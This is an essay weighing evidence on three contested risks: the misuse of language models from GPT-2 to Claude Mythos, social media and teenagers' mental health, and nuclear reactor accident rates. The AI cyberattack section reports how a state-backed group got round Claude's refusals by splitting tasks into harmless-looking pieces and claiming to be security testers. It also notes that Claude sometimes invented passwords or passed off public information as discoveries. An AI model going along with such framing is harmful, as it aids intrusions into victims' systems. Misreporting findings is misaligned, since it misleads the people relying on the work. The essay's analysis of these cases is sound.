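Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, proposed deciding such cases by whether a technology is destructive or deceptive. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he argued that society must restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. He thought Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could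 be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2, if necessary after a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

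OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The first, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size, came out with the announcement. Larger ones followed in May and August, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November. Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners studied what people could do with the model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2, some of which a person had selected. According to OpenAI, 72 per cent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material, and it then produced propaganda for four ideologies.

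Although GPT-2 could plainly be misused, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, and it added that it could not know of every threat. The finding was also based on use of the smaller versions, since only partners had used the full one.

Another reason for the release was that the full model was hardly more convincing than the version before it. In Cornell's surveys, its text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version. But the May version had scored only 6.07. A developer who compares each model only with the last one can approve a long series of small increases without ever assessing the total increase.

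### How people misused GPT-3

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its next model. From June 2020 it let developers use GPT-3 through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse and cut off offenders. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malicious software written with Codex, its programming model. It also found people using its models to write spam for dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, which it had planned for much less.

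As a precaution, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be more dangerous than long articles.

These surprises are somewhat credible because OpenAI had designed its monitoring to catch political content, so it should have noticed if political misuse had dominated. But OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether influence campaigns were rare or just outnumbered by spam. The company concluded that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. It learned this by running the model on its own servers, so the experience supports supervised access more than it supports publishing the weights.

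### The 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected AI to flood voters with convincing lies, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted that it would not. They argued that false stories were already cheap to produce and that the hard part was getting people to see and believe them. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they checked this against every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections.

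In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that each of the other deceptions would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. An impersonator could have recorded the fake phone call in which President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the American election, found cheap fakes, such as misleadingly edited videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

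Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may have many gaps. Those gaps are probably not random, since a fake is recorded only if someone recognises it, and a machine-written article is harder to recognise than a president's cloned voice. They also estimate costs one item at a time, which matters more for an operation that publishes thousands of articles than for a single phone call.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied an operation of that size, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence campaign. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from partisan outlets word for word. Its operators then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the political slant they wanted. The result was almost exactly what OpenAI had feared in 2019. Daily output rose to 2.4 times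 its earlier level and covered a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones.

Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time. They also measured what DC Weekly published, not its effect on votes. The site could already copy articles for free, so it was not short of propaganda, and Kapoor and Narayanan may still be right that extra supply makes little difference. But this propagandist evidently found AI useful, and a count of deepfakes could easily have missed that use.

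Researchers also disagree about what to worry about next. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* describes a study that found no conclusive evidence that AI content changed the result of any major election, but warned that it was eroding trust in information. *Don't Panic Yet* raises the possibility that alarm about AI itself reduces trust in democracy. A survey that found falling trust would be consistent with both views, so it could not settle the disagreement.

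The low number of deepfakes in 2024 may also have depended on conditions that can change. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different study with a similar title, found that influencers and political consultants tend to use AI openly or to promote a candidate, because hidden or hostile uses carry legal and reputational risks. *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), an article in The American Prospect, suggests that those risks were deterring fewer people by April 2026. Most of the state laws it describes only require political actors to disclose that they used AI. Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's articles on readers, told the magazine that legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems". More deepfakes do not necessarily mean more deceived voters, but the low numbers from 2024 are no longer a reliable basis for predictions.

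### Why so little misuse came to light

In 2025, OpenAI judged that its caution over GPT-2 had been out of proportion to the model's apparent power. It based this judgement on its new view of AI progress and cited no figures on misuse. People found little misuse of GPT-2, which seems to support the judgement, but this may have been because the model was too weak to be worth misusing, because they could not detect the misuse, or because OpenAI's caution worked.

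OpenAI's caution cannot explain much about why fears of GPT-2's misuse did not come true after November 2019, because from then on anyone could download the full model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that similar fears about the American election a year later did not come true either. Caution is a better explanation for GPT-3, because OpenAI was reviewing uses and banning offenders throughout.

Poor detection is harder to rule out. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95 per cent of GPT-2's text. If it also mistook 5 per cent of human writing for GPT-2's, and 1 post in 100 came from GPT-2 (both figures are invented), it would correctly flag 95 posts in 10,000 and wrongly flag 495. About 84 per cent of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. Wack and colleagues could name the model behind DC Weekly because the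 site's operators had carelessly published a note that GPT-3 attached to an article.

Finding no misuse is stronger evidence that none occurred if observers were likely to detect it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 groups had used GPT-2 for propaganda, and that each independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The chance that all of them escaped notice would be about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). If each had a 50 per cent chance of exposure, it would be about one in a million. Nobody knows whether the real chance of exposure was closer to 5 or 50 per cent.

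Little misuse of GPT-2 was recorded, probably mainly because the model was weak. In one of OpenAI's examples of its output, scientists discover a species named after its distinctive horn, and the next sentence describes the animals as four-horned. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent. If so, it could not count on a similar record for later models.

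In hindsight, OpenAI was more cautious than GPT-2 required. It could not have known this in February 2019, and the nine-month delay did little harm unless one shares EFF's fear that it would teach other companies to keep their research secret. Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, has drawn a mixed lesson. Willison (2024) reports that Clark now wants great caution in giving governments new powers over AI, because they seldom give powers back. But he still stands by the recommendation, made alongside GPT-2, that governments should systematically monitor how AI's abilities and effects develop.

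### AI-run cyberattacks

A more serious kind of misuse appeared once models could carry out long tasks by themselves. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty companies and government agencies and broke into a small number of them.

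People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. They got around its trained refusals by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to be testing defences for a security firm. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security specialists were sceptical of the 80-90% figure. They had some reason to be, since only Anthropic could see what its model had done. Anthropic itself said that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. But the case would still matter if the true share were half that, because Claude carried out parts of real attacks, whereas GPT-2 only produced text for someone else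 to use.

Others soon adopted the method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some of them, one person ran a campaign against many victims, which would have required several skilled people a year earlier. Anyone can now download software that automates much of the process. Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. That number is more useful than OpenAI's "hundreds" of GPT-3 offenders, but nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from it without knowing how many attackers Anthropic missed.

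The company says it continues to release such models because defenders need the same abilities. It used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage case. The argument is fair when defenders can act as fast as attackers, but many organisations take a long time to fix their software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release so that defenders could use it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software.

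The case for this restriction was better than the case for withholding GPT-2, even by the standards of the 2019 critics. EFF had complained that no manufacturer could fix the problem GPT-2 posed, but software companies can fix the flaws that Mythos finds, and a delay gives them time to do so. Zhang's principle also supports the restriction, because knowing that attackers exist does not repair a server. Anthropic also published details of some flaws after the software's makers had fixed them, which outsiders could check, whereas OpenAI had mostly listed possible dangers. The programmer Simon Willison, who had criticised Anthropic's jailbreak contest, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

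EFF's worry about who decides still applies, because Anthropic chose which organisations got the model, and an attacker may prefer targets not on the list. The company always planned to make models of this class widely available once it had better safeguards, and in June it released Fable 5 with the filters described earlier. On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access, where security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks.

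OpenAI also became more restrictive. In September 2026 it limited the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Both steps are consistent with its doctrine of iterative deployment, which allows that some models may be too risky to release widely. But the doctrine includes no rule for recognising such a model, and if a developer waits for misuse to prove the danger, it will already have released the model.

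By August 2026 Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and it credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos, Fable had been public for only about two months, and attackers were doing well enough with older Claude models. Someone who thought the restrictions unnecessary would also have expected little misuse at first.

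The evidence from 2019 to 2024 answered the question fairly well for the models of those years. Releasing them led to spam, some propaganda and other abuse, but not to the collapse of public debate that some people had feared. This does not show that releasing Mythos without restrictions would have been safe, because Mythos is far more capable and the harm it could do does not depend on persuading anybody.

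### Open weights

Much of the argument for open weights is still the one Zhang made for publishing GPT-2. Researchers can build on a published model without repeating expensive work, and they can check its maker's claims. The EFF added that a few organisations already dominated AI research and that secrecy would concentrate it further. OpenAI later kept GPT-3 on its own servers, which fits that prediction, although it might have done so for commercial reasons anyway.

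Experience also gives some support to releasing model weights openly. When Meta released its LLaMA model openly in 2023, news outlets reported fears of widespread misinformation. LLaMA was far more powerful than GPT-2, yet Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence that anyone had used it, or any other language model, to persuade voters on a large scale. Filters cannot explain this finding, since people could run LLaMA without them.

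The same lack of control makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic caught the espionage group because the attack ran through Anthropic's servers. A group running an open model on its own machines would leave the developer no record, and investigators would have to trace the attack from its victims. The absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred when the model is open than when its developer monitors it.

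Restrictions on closed models stay useful only until someone publishes a comparable open one. Six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced it, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. But nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had held back its own large version. OpenAI was able to delay for that long partly because other developers chose to cooperate, which they had less reason to do once such models became valuable products.

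Anthropic expects other developers to match Mythos's abilities before long, possibly including some who are less careful about who uses them. Restricting Mythos will have worked to the extent that software makers fix the flaws it found before that happens. Investigators could measure this by counting how many of those flaws remained unfixed when the first comparable open model appeared. Anthropic promised in April to report within 90 days on what its partners had fixed, and outsiders would learn more about the value of withholding a model from regular figures of that kind than from another year without incident.

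## Social media and teenagers' mental health

Researchers can study far more experience with social media than with any language model. American teenagers spend nearly five hours a day on it, according to *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026). Yet researchers still disagree about whether it is a main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Most Western teenagers got social media on their phones within the same few years in the early 2010s, and nobody can observe the same generation growing up without it.

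Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in his book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are largely responsible for the decline in teenagers' mental health. He wants phone-free schools and, according to *Unsettled science on social media* (Thorp, 2024), minimum ages of 14 for smartphones and 16 for social media. The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the effects are small or mixed. In a 2015 review, summarised by Boing Boing (2019), Odgers and a colleague found that most of what happens to children online mirrors their lives offline, and that technology benefits some children but adds to the risks of others, such as those who already have mental health problems. That view is a reason to prefer helping vulnerable children over setting one rule for everybody.

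Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch separate the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers today from the question of whether it caused the decline in their mental health in the 2010s. Part of the safety question is easy to answer. In an internal Instagram survey disclosed by a whistleblower, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Researchers can establish this kind of harm without a comparison group, because the victim knows what happened and where. They need one to link social media to depression, because a depressed teenager can't tell whether she would have been depressed anyway.

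Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. A decline in so many places suggests a common cause, such as smartphones, but the cause is hard to confirm because there are few places without a decline to compare them with.

### What large surveys can measure

*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed three large surveys with 355,358 participants. Researchers using such data must choose how to measure technology use and well-being and which other influences to control for, and some choices will produce a striking result by chance. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran the analysis under the full range of reasonable choices. Technology use never explained more than 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, and they judged the effect too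 small to justify a change in policy.

A share of 0.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06 (the square root of 0.004). If the whole association were causal, raising a teenager's use by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between people, would lower well-being by 0.06 standard deviations. One teenager would hardly notice the change, but if 10 per cent of teenagers were below some threshold for poor well-being and everyone's well-being fell by that amount, about 11 per cent would then be below it. Whether an effect of this size is too small to matter depends partly on how burdensome the remedy would be.

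Critics think the figure is too low. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* objects that several studies with small results counted television, which has a weaker link to well-being than digital media has. Some also adjusted for factors such as physical activity, which may be one of the ways heavy use does harm. In many surveys, teenagers who use no digital media are slightly worse off than light users, and well-being then declines as use increases. A straight line fitted to that curve can understate the harm of heavy use.

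The surveys also rely on teenagers' own estimates of their use, and *Adolescents’ online communication and well-being* warns against substituting such estimates for objective measurement. If half (an invented figure) of the variation in those estimates were random error, the true share would be 0.8 per cent instead of 0.4, which is still small. The association may also overstate social media's effect, because depressed teenagers may turn to social media more. Odgers disagrees with Haidt's side about how much of the association runs that way, according to After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*.

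The main weakness, which better measurement would not fix, is that every teenager in these surveys lives among people who use social media. Suppose social media made all the pupils in a school equally unhappy, including those without accounts, because their friends had stopped meeting after class. The correlation between use and well-being would be zero, however great the harm. Orben and Przybylski compared heavier users with lighter ones, but could not compare either group with teenagers in a world without social media. This gives Haidt's supporters good reason to discount the 0.4 per cent, but they would still need evidence that a hidden effect exists.

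### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the general public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). During those two and a half years, students at colleges that didn't yet have Facebook were a comparison group for students at colleges that did. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook arrived at colleges with surveys of students' mental health.

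Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of students reporting depression rose from 25 to 29 per cent at a college that got Facebook between two surveys, and from 22 to 24 per cent at a college that did not have it yet. The increase was 4 points at the first college and 2 at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 2 points. The second college's lower starting level does not matter, provided the two shares would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

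Braghieri and his colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Other evidence suggested that they were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Because a whole college got Facebook at about the same time, the study can pick up effects on friendships and social life that the large surveys miss. It is probably the best single study for Haidt's side.

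Odgers, Orben or Przybylski could accept this finding and still doubt that it explains the decline in teenagers' mental health in the 2010s. The participants were college students using an early Facebook before most people had smartphones, and the researchers describe the effects as short-to-medium-run in their VoxEU summary. A 13-year-old with TikTok on her phone may be more vulnerable than those students were, or may have learned to ignore what upset them. Two years later, the US National Academies concluded that the published research does not establish that social media changes adolescents' health across the population (quoted in Mansfield, 2025).

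### Quitting alone

Researchers can also choose users at random, ask them to stop for a few weeks, and compare them with users who carry on. Random choice rules out the possibility that unhappiness caused the difference in use. But each participant leaves while friends stay, so the participant may feel excluded and the trial may miss the benefit of everyone leaving. Haidt's supporters can therefore discount a trial that finds no benefit. Their critics can discount a trial that finds one, since people who know they have quit may report feeling better because they expect to.

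In a 2023 experiment, American college students were more willing to give up social media if their peers did too. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked them how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. Haidt and Rausch report average answers of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students were told to suppose that most others on their campus would give it up as well, the average fell below zero, meaning that they would pay for it to happen. These answers measure what students want, not how quitting would affect their mental health, but they are good evidence that an experiment in which individuals quit alone tests a different change from the one Haidt proposes.

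### The 2025 consensus statement

No study had been decisive, so Capraro, Globig and colleagues (2025) tried to establish what experts could agree on. For *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use…*, they asked more than 120 researchers to assess 26 claims drawn from Haidt's book. The researchers first gave their opinions and suggested evidence. Reviewers then summarised the evidence on each claim, and the researchers rated the accuracy of the summaries over up to three rounds.

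Nearly all the panel agreed that teenagers' mental health had declined in several Western countries, and 97.6 per cent agreed that heavy use of phones and social media can cause some sleep problems. They found mainly correlations between heavy use and attention problems or addictive behaviour. More than 56 per cent had expected Haidt's policies to help, but 93.7 per cent agreed that the evidence was insufficient to support or challenge a minimum age of 16.

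Arslan (2025), in *Consensus*, objected that the exercise was premature. He found at least seven claims for which many participants had said in the first round that field studies demonstrated cause and effect, but the final statement cited no such studies. His count is approximate because he used an AI model for most of it and checked one claim by hand. The panel could also correct participants' first-round mistakes in later rounds.

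Arslan also knew of at least two scholars who stayed away because they distrusted the process. Capraro and colleagues invited Odgers, Orben and Przybylski, but none is listed as an author, though they may have answered anonymously. Participants with more critical views also seem to have dropped out more often. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they weaken the verdict on the age limit less, because a panel biased towards Haidt would, if anything, have judged his proposal too favourably.

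Haidt and Rausch presented the statement in their newsletter, After Babel, as further support for acting without perfect information. Their position is consistent with the statement's findings, since people can agree that evidence is thin and still disagree about what to do meanwhile. They want to use the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable side wins. They argue that a needless age limit would do little harm, because children would only have to wait, while needless delay could harm millions. Some of the panel thought an age limit could do more harm to gay and transgender teenagers and those with disabilities, who rely on social media more than others for support. More data on average mental health would not settle that part of the argument.

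### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers ten platforms to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Children and parents face no penalty, but a platform that systematically fails to comply faces a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, a maximum the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

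The law changes many teenagers' access at once, as Facebook's arrival did, but this time researchers had time to prepare. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) describes a baseline survey of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, in the weeks before the law took effect. Researchers will follow these families until late 2027. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* adds that they will track the phone use of those who agree and link the surveys to education and health records. They have published their plan, and Orben is one of their advisers, which should make the results harder for sceptics to dismiss.

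The results so far cover only the first three months. They come from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both surveys, and from their parents.

| Measure | Before the law | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
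| Parent unaware that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. When asked why they still had accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The government had earlier cited 4.7 million accounts that platforms removed or restricted, but Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans* notes that this figure is not a count of children who lost access.

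A smaller study from the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 teenagers, including some too old to be affected by the law. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger teenagers too, comparing their use before and after the law understates its effect.

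Neither study provides much evidence yet for or against Haidt's theory. Suppose that giving up social media improved a child's well-being by a substantial 0.2 standard deviations. Since the share of children using it fell by only 4.4 percentage points, average well-being would rise by about 0.009 standard deviations. The smallest change in average scores that eSafety reported as statistically significant was 0.09, ten times as large. The survey was therefore likely to find no improvement, whether social media does serious harm or none. The result is evidence that the law was poorly enforced, and eSafety says that the conditions for judging the law's benefits do not yet exist.

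Stronger enforcement would only partly help, because eSafety plans to compare children who keep their accounts with those who lose them, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them. Children also change as they get older, regardless of the law. A child who was 10 when the law began will not turn 16 until 2031, four years after the last planned survey, so the study cannot show what a whole adolescence without social media accounts is like.

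Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are moving towards similar laws and may provide better comparisons. If the laws take effect at different times, researchers could compare the countries much as Braghieri and his colleagues compared colleges, though there are fewer countries and they differ more from one another.

### What would have answered the question sooner

The most useful step would have been to introduce social media to groups of people in a random order. Facebook was already adding colleges one at a time, so it could have drawn the order by lot and surveyed students at every college before and after. Apart from when they got access, the early and late colleges would have differed only by chance. Platforms could have done the same for younger teenagers, school by school, so that friends got access together.

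Such a trial could have been done with only 100 schools, half of them chosen at random to wait, and 100 pupils surveyed in each. Researchers would have had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, assuming that pupils at the same school are slightly more alike in mental health than pupils at different schools (an intraclass correlation of 0.02). They would also have needed parents' consent and a wait long enough to measure more than the effect of novelty.

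AEI observes that such a trial is nearly impossible now that social media is everywhere. Companies could still randomise some of its features, for example by switching off night-time notifications or automatic recommendations for whole schools at a time. Researchers would also need the companies' records of what each teenager saw and when, with the families' permission. The companies own this data, and a survey that measures only hours of use cannot distinguish messages to a friend from videos about self-harm. Orben and Przybylski's analysis had this weakness, as an expert told the Science Media Centre when it was published. Records from before smartphones spread would have been even more valuable, but it is too late to collect them.

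## Nuclear reactor safety

Investigators can usually work out what destroyed a nuclear reactor, but they have had few cases to study. Commercial nuclear power has had three famous accidents in seventy years, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. People still disagree about how often to expect another such accident.

Uranium fuel keeps producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction, so even a reactor that has shut down needs cooling. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry guide from the World Nuclear Association, lists the barriers that contain this material in a typical plant: ceramic fuel pellets, sealed metal tubes around them, a steel vessel up to 30 centimetres thick, and a concrete containment building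 with walls at least a metre thick. Plants also have back-up pumps and power supplies to maintain cooling.

Supporters of this approach think engineers can calculate how likely the layers are to fail together and make that probability acceptably small. Critics, above all the sociologist Charles Perrow, think a reactor is so complicated, and leaves so little time to correct mistakes, that sooner or later it will fail in a way nobody included in the calculation.

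### The 1975 estimate

In 1957 an American government study estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to calculate how often reactor cores would melt. His team could not measure the rate because reactors of the kind it studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year), and none had melted. By the formula used for driverless cars, that record was compatible with a rate as high as one melt per 67 reactor-years.

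The team broke the accident into smaller failures that had happened often enough to estimate their rates. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and works back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team examined thousands of such paths and added up the results.

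The study estimated a total of about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the hundred reactors expected in the United States by 1980. It predicted that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated the chance of an accident at those hundred reactors killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

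The study acknowledged that nobody could prove it had covered every path to an accident, but described a serious omission as unlikely. According to a history hosted by the NRC, fault trees were good at exposing unexpected weak points in a plant, but producing realistic odds of a meltdown also required plenty of data and engineers who could imagine all the important accident sequences, "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before". In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, ten weeks before the core at Three Mile Island melted.

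### Which accidents, which reactors

The estimate can now be compared with a much longer record. According to *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025), a report by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 653 reactors had accumulated about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024. The accident rate depends on what one counts.

| Events counted | Number | Reactor-years per event |
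|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 2 | 10,100 |
| Those two and Three Mile Island | 3 | 6,700 |
| Melted cores, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 4,000 |
| Those five and a partial melt at Greifswald, East Germany, in 1989 | 6 | 3,400 |

The World Nuclear Association refers to "two major" accidents in its summary and "three significant" ones further down. Counting melted cores seems natural because the 1975 estimate was a chance per reactor, but one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, so those three are not independent tests of the estimate.

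If the true rate had been one in 20,000 reactor-years for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents by now would have been about 8 per cent. Three accidents in 20,200 reactor-years are compatible with any rate from one in 2,300 to one in 33,000. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate of one in 20,000 was too low. The study also gave its probabilities of fatal accidents a margin of error of a factor of five. If the same margin applies to core melts, a rate of one in 4,000 is just within it.

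Some published accident rates combine different kinds of reactor. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers calculated one meltdown in 4,600 reactor-years from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1957 fire at Windscale in England. Windscale made plutonium for the military, so the fire should be counted only if the total includes the operating years of military reactors. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* calculates one meltdown in 1,900 reactor-years from ten core melts, but warns that many of them happened in experimental reactors and most in the industry's early years. By contrast, *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the Rasmussen study's report number, defended the study partly by adding the US Navy's reactors to the world's civilian ones.

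*Should We Do Without Nuclear Power for Fear of an Accident?* (2022), from the French campaign group Sauvons le Climat, objects to any worldwide accident rate because accidents depend on a reactor's design, its operator and its regulator. The objection is fair, but a narrower count gives a less precise estimate. American plants have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt in a reactor of the type Rasmussen studied. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from one in 900 to one in 200,000 per reactor-year, which is too wide a range to prove anyone right.

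After an accident, people also tend to count fewer reactors as comparable to their own. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, other countries commonly respond that "we don't build our reactors that way", or that they do not operate them that way. This may be true each time, but it would be more convincing if they had said before the accident which foreign reactors resembled their own.

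Other researchers have tried to get more data by counting less severe events. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) used press reports and archives to compile 99 incidents with their costs, and found that earlier estimates of how often incidents cost over a billion dollars were about a hundred times too low. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that nearly all such historical studies find the calculated risks far too low. But cost is a different measure from the number of melted cores. The database includes lost production and damage to the plant, whereas Rasmussen's property figures left out the plant.

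Near-misses are more frequent still. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the NRC, reports 14 at American plants in 2012, each of which raised the chance of a core melt at least tenfold. They resemble the engine shutdowns that aviation regulators counted, but they are harder to use as evidence. If the usual rate is one core melt in 20,000 years and each near-miss raised it exactly tenfold for a month (an invented duration), the 14 together would add about a 1 in 1,900 chance of a core melt. Analysts also have to calculate the tenfold increase with the kind of model whose accuracy is in dispute.

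### Weinberg's mice

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped develop the water-cooled reactor, anticipated this difficulty. *Science and trans-science* (Weinberg, 1972) introduced the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. They may be questions of fact that an experiment might settle in principle, but nobody could carry out that experiment.

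His first example was the effect of small doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, or 0.15 roentgens, should raise the rate by half a per cent. A dose that small mattered because the yearly limit for people living near a nuclear plant was 170 millirems. Detecting the increase would require about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

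The number is so large because it grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. Detecting an effect 30 times as big would take only about a nine-hundredth as many mice, but Weinberg estimated that this would still be about 10 million. And an experiment that found no effect could never rule out a smaller one.

His second example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers had put at around one in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Scientists can establish that a catastrophe would follow if all of a reactor's safety rods failed at the wrong moment, but experts disagreed about whether they could all fail, and no feasible test would settle the question.

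A letter published in reply, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, suggested separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The rate of core melts in older reactors was of the second kind, since science could not determine it in 1972 but now can, roughly. For a new design, the wait for operating experience starts again. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites Westinghouse's claim that its AP1000 reactor will have one core melt in about two million reactor-years. The physicist M. V. Ramana contrasts such figures with the five severe accidents that commercial reactors had in their first 15,000 or so reactor-years.

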